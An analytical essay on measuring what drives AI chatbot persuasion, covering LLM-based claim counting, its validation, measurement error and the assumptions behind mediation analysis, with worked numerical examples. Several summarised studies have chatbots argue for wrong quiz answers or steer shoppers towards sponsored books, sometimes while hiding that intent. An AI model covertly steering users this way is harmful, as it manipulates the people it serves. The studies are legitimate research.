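An average of 0.43 pp is compatible with larger effects on some people. If personalization made a chatbot 4.3 pp more persuasive with one person in ten and had no effect on the rest, the average would still be 0.43 pp. Hackenburg and Margetts found that tailored messages persuaded people aged 46 or over more than younger people. Age was one of several traits they checked, so the result needs testing on a new sample. Tailoring could also help with some people and backfire with others, as the mistargeted messages suggest.

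Personalization might work better with richer data. The models in the 707-issue study had at most an attitude score, a written explanation and nine survey answers. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can store information about their users, which may include months of conversations about money, health and family. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) say in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that they never concluded that personalization doesn't work, and that they expect future experiments to find advantages.

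Researchers will have to test personalization on real people. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a study in which simulated users predicted that personalized chatbots would substantially increase environmentally friendly behaviour. When real people used the chatbots, personalization made no significant difference.

Personal data can also help a campaign decide whom to contact. These experiments randomly assigned people to tailored or untailored messages, so they measured only the benefit of changing what the AI says. A campaign could benefit from using the same data to find undecided voters, even if it didn't tailor its messages to them.

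## Counting the information in a conversation

Models given the same instruction to use facts can differ in how many they give. With the same information prompt, Grok-3 made about three times as many fact-checkable claims per conversation as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. To study the information itself, researchers therefore have to count the claims in each transcript. Having people read hundreds of thousands of messages would cost too much, so researchers use a language model to count the claims.

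### From transcript to number

In the 707-issue study, Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to list the fact-checkable claims in each of the 668,823 messages that the persuading models had written. It found 466,769 claims, or about seven for every ten messages. A version of GPT-4o that could search the web then rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, citing sources and briefly explaining each score.

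GPT-4o's instructions for the first step were to list every claim in a complete form, keeping any country, date, source or qualification, and to leave out common knowledge and very obvious statements. Each claim had to make sense outside the message, because nobody can check "it carried 1,100 passengers a night" without knowing what "it" was. GPT-4o received one message at a time, so it may sometimes have had to guess at something that only an earlier message explained.

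In the second step, the researchers treated any claim that scored above 50 as accurate. Conversations without claims have no accuracy score, so comparisons of average accuracy between prompts leave them out. In Study 3, this excluded about 26% of conversations under the other prompts but fewer than 1% under the information prompt.

### Counting claims in one reply

Suppose a chatbot arguing for all-night buses writes a reply of six sentences. Two careful people could count its claims very differently.

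| Sentence | Low count | High count | Why they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of people in this town work at night. | 0 | 1 | It is checkable but obvious |
| Last winter's trial cost £400,000, carried 1,100 passengers a night and cut drink-driving arrests by 12 percent. | 1 | 4 | One sentence holds three facts, and "cut" adds a claim about cause |
| That was money well spent. | 0 | 0 | Both treat it as an opinion |
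| A permanent service would attract even more passengers. | 0 | 1 | It is a prediction, which nobody can check yet, though a forecast might support it |
| Someone who finishes a shift at three still has to get home. | 0 | 0 | Both treat it as a reason, not a checkable fact |
| With 1,100 people on board every night, nobody can say the buses ran empty. | 0 | 1 | It repeats an earlier figure |
| **Total** | **1** | **7** | |

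The instructions Hackenburg and colleagues used would probably produce a count of three: the cost, the passengers and the arrests. GPT-4o would be unlikely to list the passenger figure twice from one message. But if the chatbot repeated the figure in its next message, GPT-4o could count it again, because it would have no record of the first count.

The claim about arrests shows how counting can affect the accuracy rating. If GPT-4o lists only "arrests fell by 12 percent", a fact-checker can confirm the figure and rate the claim accurate, even if the buses did not cause the fall.

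*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes three tests for this kind of extraction. The original text should support each extracted claim, the list should cover everything checkable and leave out the rest, and each claim should carry enough context for a fact-checker to reach the right verdict. The paper also introduces Claimify, an extraction method that flags text with several plausible meanings when the context doesn't settle which one is right. In the paper's benchmark, the source text supported 99% of the claims that Claimify extracted. This suggests that Claimify rarely invents claims, but it doesn't settle how to count them, because the sentence about the trial supports one combined claim as well as it supports three separate ones.

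### Checking the model against people

Hackenburg and colleagues hired two professional fact-checkers to count the claims in 198 messages and rate their accuracy. They averaged the two fact-checkers' answers for each message and compared the averages with the model's answers. The correlation was 0.87 for the number of claims (95% CI 0.84 to 0.90) and 0.84 for accuracy (0.79 to 0.88). The results for each fact-checker separately were less uniform.

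| Comparison | Correlation for number of claims | Correlation for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model and fact-checker A | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Model and fact-checker B | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Fact-checker A and fact-checker B | 0.78 | 0.67 |

The two professionals disagreed with each other about as much as either disagreed with the model. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the task, since even experts differ on what counts as a "claim".

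A model's claim counts can correlate perfectly with people's counts and still be wrong. If people find 1, 3 and 5 claims in three messages, the correlation is 1 whether the model finds 4, 6 and 8 (three too many each time) or 2, 6 and 10 (twice as many). A constant surplus doesn't change the estimated effect of each additional claim, but double-counting halves it. A validation study should therefore report the average difference between the model's counts and people's counts as well as the correlation. It should also compare the lists of claims, since two counters can reach the same total with different claims.

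The choice of messages probably also raised the correlation. The researchers selected messages with claim counts spread evenly from 0 to 10. This tests the method across a wide range, but ordinary messages vary much less. In the conversations that the 198 messages came from, messages averaged only about 0.4 claims, and it is harder to tell zero claims from one than zero from ten. For example, if the true counts have a standard deviation of 3.2 and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 1.8, the correlation between true and measured counts is 0.87. If the true counts had a standard deviation of only 1.5 and the errors stayed the same size, the correlation would be 0.64. The real fall may be smaller, because a model probably makes smaller mistakes on messages with few claims.

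All 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the check doesn't show how well the method works on the other 18 models, some of which wrote far more densely. If GPT-4o splits claims more finely in one model's lists than in another's paragraphs, some of the difference between those models' counts will be an artefact.

### What the number leaves out

A count gives every claim the same weight. A reply with the figures for the bus service's cost, passengers and arrests contains three claims. A reply with the depot's opening date, the number of seats on each bus and the name of the operator also contains three, but it gives little reason to support the service.

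The count also doesn't record whether a fact was new to the reader. A nurse who took the bus all winter knows it was busy, while someone who drives everywhere may not. Leaving common knowledge out of the count helps a little, but it applies the same standard to everyone. One solution is to ask people directly. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* had participants rate how new the AI's information was and how good its arguments were. Researchers could also show people the main facts before the conversation and ask which ones they already knew, but this would give the control group some of the information too.

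Arguments without a checkable fact add nothing to the count, so a conversation with a low count can still contain many reasons. Under the moral reframing prompt in the 707-issue study, for example, models made about one to two claims per conversation, but they may have given many reasons based on fairness or loyalty.

### Other ways to measure information

The simplest alternative is to count words. Anyone can reproduce the result exactly, but it gives compliments the same weight as statistics. Word counts are still useful alongside claim counts because "information density", despite its name, is the total number of claims in a conversation, not the number per word.

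An AI can make more claims in a conversation but fewer per word. In their 2026 comparison of AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found about 37 claims per conversation when the AI wrote freely and about 12 when it had to keep its replies short. The replies averaged 294 and 55 words respectively, and the conversations lasted about six and a half turns in both cases. The unrestricted AI therefore made roughly one claim every 50 words, and the restricted AI made roughly one every 30.

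Another option is to ask people how much they learned. In the 707-issue study, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel like I learned a lot" from 0 to 100. The researchers used these ratings as a check in case writing style had biased both GPT-4o and the professional fact-checkers, and their main results came out much the same. But the ratings and the counts don't always agree about which model was most informative. These are the Study 3 results for the information prompt:

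| Model | Claims per conversation | "I learned a lot" (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 35.3 | 74.8 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 27.8 | 80.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | 22.3 | 78.6 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 10.9 | 72.5 |

Grok-3 made more than three times as many claims as the older GPT-4o, yet people reported learning only about 2 points more from it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Perhaps readers skimmed its replies, or many of its claims were repetitive or irrelevant. GPT-4o may also have split Grok-3's sentences too finely when it counted the claims.

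These ratings, like those in the petition study, may be higher simply because the person has changed their mind. A short quiz on the facts would measure learning more directly, though people can remember a fact without finding it convincing.

Researchers can also have a model judge which strategies a conversation used. Hackenburg and colleagues gave GPT-4o the original strategy instructions and had it score a random sample of 1,000 conversations from 0 to 100 on each strategy. Under every prompt, the strategy the persuading model had been told to use received the highest average score. Such ratings can detect a careful, evidence-focused explanation that contains few separate claims, and they cover technique as well as information. But no human raters checked these scores, and the researchers warn that having one AI judge another may be circular. A grader that has read the instruction to tell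 emotional stories might also give a high score to a clumsy attempt.

### How random errors shrink a slope

Even if a counter is right on average, random mistakes can make information look less persuasive than it is. Some conversations with few claims get counts that are too high, and some with many get counts that are too low. The high and low groups become mixed, so the difference in attitudes between them shrinks. Statisticians call this attenuation. In the simplest case, where the errors are unrelated to the true counts and to people's attitudes,

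observed slope = true slope × V / (V + E)

Here V is the variance of the true counts and E is the variance of the errors. The fraction V / (V + E) is the reliability of the count. Suppose each claim adds 0.30 pp, the true counts have a standard deviation of 4, and the errors have a standard deviation of 2. Then V is 16 and E is 4, so the reliability is 0.8 and the analyst will find a slope of 0.24 pp.

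By the same formula, if the fact-checkers' average were the exact truth, a correlation of 0.87 would mean a reliability of 0.87 squared, or 0.76, and a true slope of 0.30 would appear as 0.23. But this calculation applies to individual messages from the validation sample. Errors in different messages partly cancel out across a whole conversation, and they matter even less in an average over thousands of conversations.

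Hackenburg and colleagues estimated their slope of 0.30 pp from averages for each prompt. In Study 3, those averages ranged from about 2 claims under moral reframing to 22 under the information prompt, and the largest standard error was 0.32. Random error on that scale would shrink the slope by less than 1%. The researchers' statistical model also allowed for the uncertainty in the averages. An analysis that compares individual conversations is much less protected against random error.

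Averaging doesn't remove systematic errors. If GPT-4o often missed facts embedded in stories, the storytelling average would be too low however many conversations it covered. Such an error could push the slope up or down, depending on how persuasive storytelling was.

Random error also affects comparisons between measures. Software can count words almost perfectly, but claim counts are noisy, and a regression tends to underestimate the association for a noisy measure and overestimate it for a closely related, accurate one. Despite this bias, when the 2026 study included both measures in the same model, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words.

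### Why counts from different studies don't match

The average conversation in the 707-issue study contained 5.6 claims, while the unrestricted AI in the 2026 study made about 37. This more than sixfold difference does not measure how much more informative AI became in a year, because the two studies used different prompts and models. The first figure covers all eight prompts and includes some very small models, while every model that argued about policy in the second study had the information prompt. A fairer comparison uses Study 3, where leading models from early 2025 averaged 21.8 claims with the information prompt.

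Newer models and longer replies may account for the rest of the gap, but the 2026 study also used its own method for extracting and checking claims. A method that splits sentences more finely would find more claims in the same text. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply 37 claims by the older study's 0.30 pp per claim. If the new method finds twice as many claims in a given conversation, each should correspond to half as much persuasion.

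Running both methods on the same transcripts would show how much of the gap comes from the difference in counting methods. Outside researchers can't easily do this because the full transcripts are private. Twenty-four example conversations from the 2026 study are public, which is enough to roughly compare how the two methods split claims but too few to reliably convert one study's counts into the other's.

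## Mediation analysis and its assumptions

Once researchers have counted the claims in each conversation, they can use mediation analysis to divide a prompt's effect into an indirect effect, which passes through the claims, and a direct effect, which covers everything else. The calculation takes two regressions and a multiplication, but it can give a badly wrong answer even with randomly assigned prompts.

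### Direct and indirect effects

Imagine one participant in an experiment on all-night buses. A chatbot with the basic prompt would give this person 4 claims, while one with the information prompt would give 10 and also sound more expert. To separate the effects of the two changes, we need to know three of this person's attitudes, one of them hypothetical.

| Prompt | Claims heard | Attitude afterwards |
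|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4 | 50 |
| Information, but with only as many claims as under the basic prompt | 4 | 52 |
| Information | 10 | 55 |

Switching prompts has a total effect of 5 points. The direct effect is the 2 points that the expert tone adds when the number of claims stays at 4. The indirect effect is the 3 points that the 6 extra claims add when the chatbot already sounds expert.

Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, write these definitions in terms of potential outcomes, the results a person would have under each treatment. Let M(0) and M(1) be the number of claims the person would hear under the basic and information prompts. Let Y(t, m) be their attitude under prompt t after hearing m claims. Then

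total effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

natural indirect effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))

natural direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

The natural direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. They are called "natural" because M(0) and M(1) are the numbers of claims each person would hear under each prompt, rather than one number the researcher sets for everyone. The indirect effect can also be defined with the basic prompt in place, as Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)). The two versions differ if, for example, a claim persuades more when the chatbot sounds expert.

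No experiment observes the same person under both prompts, but random assignment lets researchers estimate the average difference between the prompts by comparing groups. This doesn't work for the middle row of the table, Y(1, M(0)), because nobody in the experiment gets the information prompt with the number of claims they would have heard under the basic one. *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) shows that when the mediator and the outcome can each take only two values, randomizing the treatment can't reveal even whether the average indirect effect is positive or negative without further assumptions.

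### Multiplying two coefficients

Most researchers fill the gap with a method that Baron and Kenny popularized in 1986. It uses two regressions:

claims = constant + a × prompt + error

attitude = constant + c′ × prompt + b × claims + error

The prompt is coded 0 for basic and 1 for information. The coefficient a is the number of claims the information prompt adds. The coefficient b is the difference in attitude associated with one more claim among people who had the same prompt. Their product, ab, estimates the indirect effect, and c′ estimates the direct effect. If the prompt adds 6 claims and each claim is associated with a half-point difference in attitude, the indirect effect is 3 points.

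Baron and Kenny also told researchers to check first that the treatment has a total effect. Imai and colleagues show that this step is unnecessary, because an indirect effect can exist even when an opposite direct effect cancels it out. They also show how to let a claim's effect depend on the prompt, by adding the product of prompt and claims to the second regression, with coefficient k. The indirect effect is then ab under the basic prompt and a(b + k) under the information prompt.

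Their main result is a proof that ab equals the average indirect effect if the regressions have the right form and sequential ignorability holds. Sequential ignorability has two parts:

{Y(t′, m), M(t)} ⊥ T given X

Y(t′, m) ⊥ M(t) given T = t and X

Here T is the prompt, X is what the researcher measured about people beforehand, and ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". The first part requires the choice of prompt to be unrelated to how people would respond, and random assignment guarantees this. The second part requires that, among people with the same prompt and the same measured characteristics, the number of claims they hear is as good as random, which an ordinary persuasion experiment does not guarantee.

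The characteristics in X also have to predate the conversation. Suppose the information prompt makes the chatbot more patient. Its patience draws out more questions, which increases the number of claims it makes, and also makes people like its position more. Because the prompt caused the patience, adding patience to the regressions doesn't solve the problem without a further assumption, even if the researcher measures it perfectly.

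### How curiosity can create an indirect effect

Curious people may be more willing to change their minds, and they may also hear more claims because they stay longer or ask more questions.

In an invented experiment, half of the people under each prompt are curious. Curious people move 12 points towards the chatbot's position and incurious people move 6. The information prompt adds 2 points for everyone because of its tone, and the chatbot's claims have no effect.

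| Person | Prompt | Claims heard | Attitude change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incurious | Basic | 4 | 6 |
| Curious | Basic | 8 | 12 |
| Incurious | Information | 10 | 8 |
| Curious | Information | 14 | 14 |

The first regression estimates a correctly. People heard an average of 6 claims under the basic prompt and 12 under the information prompt, so a is 6. The second regression compares people who had the same prompt. Under each prompt, curious people heard 4 more claims than the others and moved 6 points further, so b is 6 ÷ 4, or 1.5 points per claim. The estimated indirect effect is 6 × 1.5, or 9 points.

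The prompt raises average attitude change from 9 to 11, so its total effect is only 2 points. Because the regression estimates an indirect effect of 9, it estimates a direct effect of −7. The true indirect effect is zero and the true direct effect is 2, but an analyst might conclude from the estimates that the claims are very persuasive and that something else about the information prompt, perhaps its length, puts people off. A larger sample would not correct this error and would make the analyst more confident in it.

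Comparing the averages for each prompt avoids the problem with curiosity, because random assignment gives both prompts the same mix of people. The information prompt adds 6 claims and 2 points, or 0.33 points per claim. This estimate is still wrong, because the claims have no effect and the prompt works entirely through tone. The calculation is valid only if the prompt affects attitudes solely through the number of claims, an assumption called the exclusion restriction. The 0.30 pp slope from the 707-issue study also comes from comparing averages, so reading it as the effect of a claim requires a similar assumption.

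Assuming no direct effect is also an odd way to study mediation because, as Imai and colleagues point out, researchers often want to know whether a direct effect exists.

Measuring curiosity before the conversation would let researchers compare equally curious people under the same prompt. If the number of claims also varied a little by chance, this comparison would correctly show that extra claims made no difference. Researchers could use the length of a person's written explanation of their view, or their interest in the issue, as a rough measure of curiosity. They couldn't use the number of questions the person asks the chatbot, because the prompt can affect that too.

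### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Researchers will never measure everything that makes people both hear more claims and change their minds. Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong the unmeasured causes would have to be to overturn a result. Imai and colleagues measure this strength by ρ (rho), the correlation between the errors in the two regressions. If sequential ignorability holds, ρ is zero. If curiosity raises both the number of claims and the attitude beyond what the regressions predict, ρ is positive. The analyst recalculates the indirect effect for a range of values of ρ and reports the value at which it reaches zero.

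In a linear model without an interaction, the estimated indirect effect through claims is zero when ρ equals the correlation between claims and attitudes among people with the same prompt. Anyone can quickly check this correlation from a scatterplot or a correlation table. It is likely to be low in persuasion experiments, because people's attitudes vary for many reasons unrelated to the conversation.

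A small ρ can be enough to eliminate a large estimate. In the curiosity example, suppose attitude changes also vary for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 18 points. The correlation between claims and attitude change under each prompt is then only 0.16, so a ρ of 0.16 reduces the estimated 9-point effect to zero. Curiosity accounts for the whole estimate even though it explains less than 3% of the variation in attitude change under each prompt.

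Imai and colleagues applied the method to a news-framing experiment in which 136 students watched a report on a Ku Klux Klan rally. One version presented the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. The public-order version lowered tolerance of the Klan by 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, and the standard analysis attributed 0.51 of those points to greater concern for public order. This indirect effect was statistically significant, but the total effect was not.

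Political ideology was an obvious possible hidden cause of both attitudes. Conservatives tend to care more about public order and may sometimes be more sympathetic to the Klan. That would make ρ positive and the real indirect effect larger than the estimate, which would fall to zero only if ρ were −0.68. A hidden cause with opposite effects on the two attitudes could still overturn the result, but only if it explained at least 27.7% of the remaining variation in each.

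The data can't determine the true value of ρ, so the researcher has to argue about which values are plausible. The method also covers only hidden causes that existed before the treatment, so it would not cover a chatbot's patience. Statisticians are still working on both the technique and its interpretation. *Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation* (2026) describes continuing interest in calibrated versions and reports that several difficulties remain for versions that don't assume a particular form for the regressions.

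### Setting the number of claims

A more direct remedy is to randomize the mediator. Spencer, Zanna and Fong (2005) argue in *Establishing a Causal Chain* that psychologists rely too much on mediation analysis. When a process is easy to measure and manipulate, they recommend a series of experiments that tests each link separately. Here, one experiment would test whether the information prompt raises the number of claims, and another would vary the number of claims and measure attitudes.

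This advice is easier to follow in AI persuasion research than in much of psychology. A researcher who thinks a news story works through anxiety can't directly set a reader's anxiety to a chosen level. The number of claims, however, is a property of the model's text, so researchers can change it before anyone reads the text.

Imai and colleagues describe several designs for estimating indirect effects this way. These are how they might work with a chatbot:

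| Design | What happens | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel | In one half of the study, only the prompt is random. In the other half, the number of claims is random too. | Setting the number of claims must not change anything else that matters. |
| Crossover | Someone who heard 4 claims under the basic prompt has a second conversation under the information prompt, also with 4 claims. | The first conversation may already have changed their mind. |
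| Encouragement | Some people, chosen at random, see a note inviting them to ask for evidence. | The result describes people who respond to the note. |

The crossover design comes closest to filling the gap in the first table, because it pairs the information prompt with the number of claims the same person heard under the basic prompt. The parallel design doesn't do this for any individual. Even after randomizing both the prompt and the claims, researchers may have to assume that a claim has the same effect under either prompt before they can calculate a single indirect effect.

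As with the no-facts prompts, removing claims can also change other features of a reply, such as its length and coherence. Encouragement is gentler and so less likely to have such side effects, but even a note inviting questions could make people more sceptical, which would affect their attitudes independently of the claims.

Bullock, Green and Ha (2010), in *Yes, But What's the Mechanism?*, welcome the move from measuring mediators to manipulating them, but warn that experiments can't remove some of the threats to mediation analysis. One threat is that effects differ between people. Suppose the information prompt gives committed opponents 10 extra claims, because they demand evidence, but none of those claims changes their attitudes. Everyone else gets 2 extra claims, each of which shifts their attitudes by 0.6 points. If the groups are the same size, the prompt adds 6 claims on average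 and each claim has an average effect of 0.3 points, so the product is 1.8 points. But opponents shift by 0 points and everyone else by 1.2, so the true average indirect effect is 0.6 points. Even if two experiments estimated the average effect at each link correctly, multiplying their estimates would give three times the true indirect effect.

### When one text has many features

Randomly assigning people fixed texts stops their curiosity from affecting what they read. But a text's other features may still explain its effect, as in the experiment on political rhetoric.

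In *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* (2021), Fong and Grimmer show that randomizing whole texts isn't enough to identify the effect of a single latent treatment. A latent treatment is a feature that a text can express in many ways, such as an attack on a political opponent. They found that an unmeasured feature could have confounded the effect of the feature being studied in 66% of the 29 survey experiments and 54% of the 13 field experiments they reviewed.

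Separating the features requires several assumptions. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong, Grimmer and colleagues, 2018) explains that any unmeasured part of a text that affects readers must be unrelated to the measured features. In a study of candidate biographies, for example, mentions of military service must not be correlated with unmeasured details that appeal to voters. *Discovering influential text using convolutional neural networks* (2024) lists further conditions from Fong and Grimmer's work, including that the features must not overlap perfectly. If all fact-heavy messages sound expert and no others do, no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of facts from the effect of tone.

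The simplest solution is to write many texts that combine the features in different ways, as in a factorial design. Newer methods also try to adjust for remaining differences between the texts. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Imai and Nakamura, 2026) adjusts the estimated effect of one feature using the numbers a language model computes internally when it produces a text, which contain information about the rest of the text.

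Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, have an algorithm search for the feature with the largest effect, rather than having the researcher name one in advance. In their running example, a lecturer wants to know which kind of course description attracts more students. The search might find that courses in one subject are more popular, which doesn't help a lecturer who has to teach a different subject. The researcher can therefore mark part of the text as fixed, such as the course's content, and search only the rest, such as the style.

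A persuasion researcher could fix the facts and ask which style works best with them, but would still have to decide whether details such as the nurse at the bus stop count as facts or style. The estimated effect of style would depend on that choice. Methods for fixed texts also don't remove the problem of a participant's curiosity in a live conversation, where the text depends on what the participant writes.

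### Does confident wording persuade people?

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, used mediation analysis to examine why an AI was more persuasive than humans. In their main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human, who argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. Quiz takers earned bonuses for accuracy, and human persuaders earned them for persuading quiz takers.

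Quiz takers chose the answer that their partner promoted 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% of the time with a human, a difference of 7.6 percentage points (95% CI 4.7 to 10.6). The paper, which the researchers revised in 2026, tests five features of the persuaders' messages as possible explanations:

- the total number of words
- how positive or negative the language was
- hedges, such as "maybe"
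- boosters, which express a high degree, such as "deeply"
- maximizers, which express an extreme, such as "completely"

When Liu and colleagues tested each feature separately, the density of maximizers had an indirect effect of 1.53 percentage points (95% CI 0.77 to 2.77). With all five features in one model, this effect was 1.41 points (0.72 to 2.69), and no other feature had a significant indirect effect. They suggest that Claude's advantage may come partly from its tendency to make extremely confident claims.

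In the combined model, the estimated indirect effect of word count was 4.84 points, more than three times as large as that of maximizers, but it was not significant because its confidence interval ran from −1.42 to 10.89. The interval is wide partly because Claude wrote about 622 more words per quiz taker than the humans did. The analysis estimates the effect of each additional word from smaller differences in length within each group and then multiplies it by 622, which magnifies any error. The result is therefore compatible with length explaining none or all of Claude's advantage, so it does not show that confidence matters more than the amount of text.

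The estimate for maximizers is more precise, but it depends on the same assumption about hidden causes. A persuader may write "definitely" more often about answers that are easy to defend, and quiz takers would accept those answers more readily anyway. The researchers also counted words without considering context, so "that isn't completely right" would raise the confidence score. They describe the analysis as exploratory and acknowledge that maximizers may stand in for other features they didn't measure.

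A second study compared another model, DeepSeek v3, with the human persuaders from the first. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often people followed their advice, but the indirect effect through the five features together was 3.24 points and the direct effect was −4.58. Liu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's confident style made it more persuasive, while something else about its messages had the opposite effect.

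This is possible, but the curiosity example produced the same pattern, a positive indirect effect and a negative direct one, when the mediator had no effect. The DeepSeek comparison is also weaker than an ordinary experiment because nobody randomly assigned participants between the two studies. Differences between the groups could therefore distort the link from persuader to wording as well as the link from wording to persuasion.

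A later experiment provides a better test of confident wording. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with expert human persuaders in 2026, and the AI was again more persuasive, but it used fewer maximizers and boosters. If such words help persuade people, using fewer of them would have reduced the AI's advantage. This point doesn't depend on sequential ignorability, because the experiment randomly assigned people to talk with an AI or a human.

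The AI also used fewer hedges, which might have made it sound more certain. Adjusting for all three kinds of word did not reduce its advantage. Unmeasured confounders could have biased this adjustment, but together the two results make confident wording an unlikely explanation for the AI's success in that study.

Confidence could still matter in the quiz. A quiz question has a right answer, and someone who doesn't know it may reasonably take a partner's certainty as a sign of knowledge. Certainty is weaker evidence about whether a policy is good. The studies also used different models, and Hackenburg and colleagues gave theirs the information prompt. A researcher could test the effect of confidence directly by keeping the arguments the same and randomly adding or removing words such as "definitely".

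### Sales tactics in a bookshop

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, analysed many more techniques at once. A shopping chatbot helped people choose an e-book while steering them towards sponsored titles picked at random. Telling the chatbot to hide its intent reduced the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 20.5 percentage points. They asked how much of that drop came from the change in the chatbot's tactics.

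The researchers listed eleven tactics, six for promoting a book and five for putting people off one. Three language models labelled every book description in about 1,200 conversations, and a tactic counted only if all three models detected it. For each conversation, the researchers then calculated how much more often the chatbot used each tactic in favour of the sponsored books. They regressed people's choices on all eleven differences to get the b coefficients, only three of which were significant.

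| Tactic | Coefficient b (pp) | Difference in use, normal chatbot (pp) | Difference in use, chatbot hiding its intent (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caveats and warnings about other books | 20.9 | 55 | 38 |
| Flat descriptions of other books | 18.9 | 42 | 8 |
| Linking a sponsored book to the person's tastes | 11.8 | 65 | 33 |

Each coefficient describes a change from treating all the books alike to using the tactic only in favour of sponsored ones. Salvi and colleagues call caveats the strongest predictor of persuasion because they have the largest coefficient. But other tactics explain more of the 20.5-point drop, because the chatbot's use of caveats changed by only 17 points when it hid its intent. Multiplying that change by the coefficient gives a rough estimate of 3.6 points, compared with 6.4 for flat descriptions and 3.8 for linking books to people's tastes.

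With all eleven tactics included, the indirect effect was 11.8 points (95% CI 5.9 to 17.6), or 57% of the drop. Adding measures of linguistic style, such as word count, reduced the unexplained part to 1.7 points, so the measured features seem to account for more than 90% of the drop.

We can learn little from that percentage about whether the features caused the drop. In the curiosity example, claims that did nothing seemed to account for 9 points of a 2-point effect. Salvi and colleagues note that the instruction's effect on tactics is causal because they randomized the instruction, but the link from tactics to choices is only an association because the model adapted its tactics to each conversation. For example, if someone says they love Nordic crime novels and a sponsored book is one, the chatbot can easily link it to their tastes, but they might have chosen it anyway.

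A tactic can also seem useless because the chatbot uses it in nearly every conversation. The normal chatbot praised sponsored books with superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often than other books. This praise had no significant association with people's choices, but there were hardly any conversations without it to compare. The researchers acknowledge this ceiling effect. An experiment that told some chatbots to avoid superlatives would better test whether superlatives influence choices.

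Mediation analysis is more reliable when the treatment barely changes the mediators, because a tactic that the treatment didn't change can't explain the treatment's effect on people's choices, however persuasive the tactic is. In another arm, Salvi and colleagues warned people about the promotion and labelled the sponsored books. The chatbot's tactics stayed almost the same, apart from occasional attempts to present sponsorship as a sign of quality, and the estimated indirect effect was close to zero (0.6 points, 95% CI −4.4 to 5.6).

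## How much of the effect information density explains

Hidden causes such as curiosity can distort comparisons between individual conversations. In the 707-issue study, Hackenburg and colleagues instead compared prompts and experimental conditions. Their analysis is the main evidence that the amount of information drives AI persuasion, and they published enough averages for others to check it.

### A line through the prompt averages

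The researchers preregistered the first part of the analysis. For each of the eight prompts, they calculated the average number of claims per conversation and the average attitude afterwards. They did this separately for the four sets of conversations (two in Study 1 and one each in Studies 2 and 3), which gave them 32 pairs of averages. They then fitted a Bayesian meta-regression, which pools estimates while allowing for the uncertainty in each one:

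average attitude = constant for that set + 0.30 × average number of claims

Each set has its own constant because the sets differed in their issues, models and participants. The slope therefore depends only on comparisons between prompts in the same set. It is 0.30 pp per claim, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 0.23 to 0.38.

Ordinary straight-line fits to the published averages give slopes of 0.40 and 0.42 for the two sets in Study 1, 0.38 for Study 2 and 0.26 for Study 3. Study 3 has the most influence on the combined figure because its prompts covered the widest range, averaging from about 2 to 22 claims per conversation. The highest average in the other sets was about 9. Study 3's slope may be lower because claims have diminishing returns, with the twentieth adding less than the fifth. But Study 3 also used a different mix of models,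 which could explain it just as well.

The combined slope doesn't depend entirely on the information prompt. The same simple calculation gives 0.34 pp per claim without that prompt, and 0.24 pp without deep canvassing and moral reframing. Those last two prompts produced few claims and persuaded people least, but they also told the model to explore the person's views first, which may have reduced persuasion for reasons unrelated to the number of claims.

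The researchers also estimated a correlation of 0.77 between claims and attitudes across prompts, with a credible interval from 0.09 to 0.99. (In a July 2025 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues reported 0.76, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99.) These intervals are so wide that we might be able to predict almost nothing or almost everything about which prompts persuade best from the number of claims.

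The correlation is much less certain than the slope because it describes differences among only eight prompts. The 32 averages used to calculate the slope come from those same eight prompts, each used four times, and a prompt with an unusual side effect probably has it every time. The calculation seems to treat the averages as separate pieces of evidence, so its interval of 0.23 to 0.38 is probably too narrow.

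### Treating prompts as instruments

This approach resembles instrumental variables, a method economists use when they can't randomize a cause directly. They find something random that changes the cause, called an instrument, and divide its effect on the outcome by its effect on the cause. Here the prompt is the instrument and the number of claims is the cause. In Study 3, the information prompt added 17.5 claims and increased persuasion by 2.81 pp compared with the basic prompt, so each claim would add 0.16 pp.

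The division is valid only if the exclusion restriction holds, which we can test because there are several prompts. If prompts changed attitudes only through the number of claims, the division would give about the same result for every prompt, apart from chance. In Study 3, the results were very different from one prompt to another.

| Prompt | Extra claims compared with the basic prompt | Difference in attitude (pp) | Difference per extra claim (pp) |
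|---|---|---|---|
| Information | +17.5 | +2.81 | 0.16 |
| Debate | +8.4 | +1.16 | 0.14 |
| Mega | +8.1 | +1.87 | 0.23 |
| Norms | +7.6 | −0.91 | −0.12 |
| Storytelling | +2.6 | −0.80 | −0.31 |
| Deep canvassing | −2.0 | −3.47 | 1.76 |
| Moral reframing | −2.2 | −1.82 | 0.81 |

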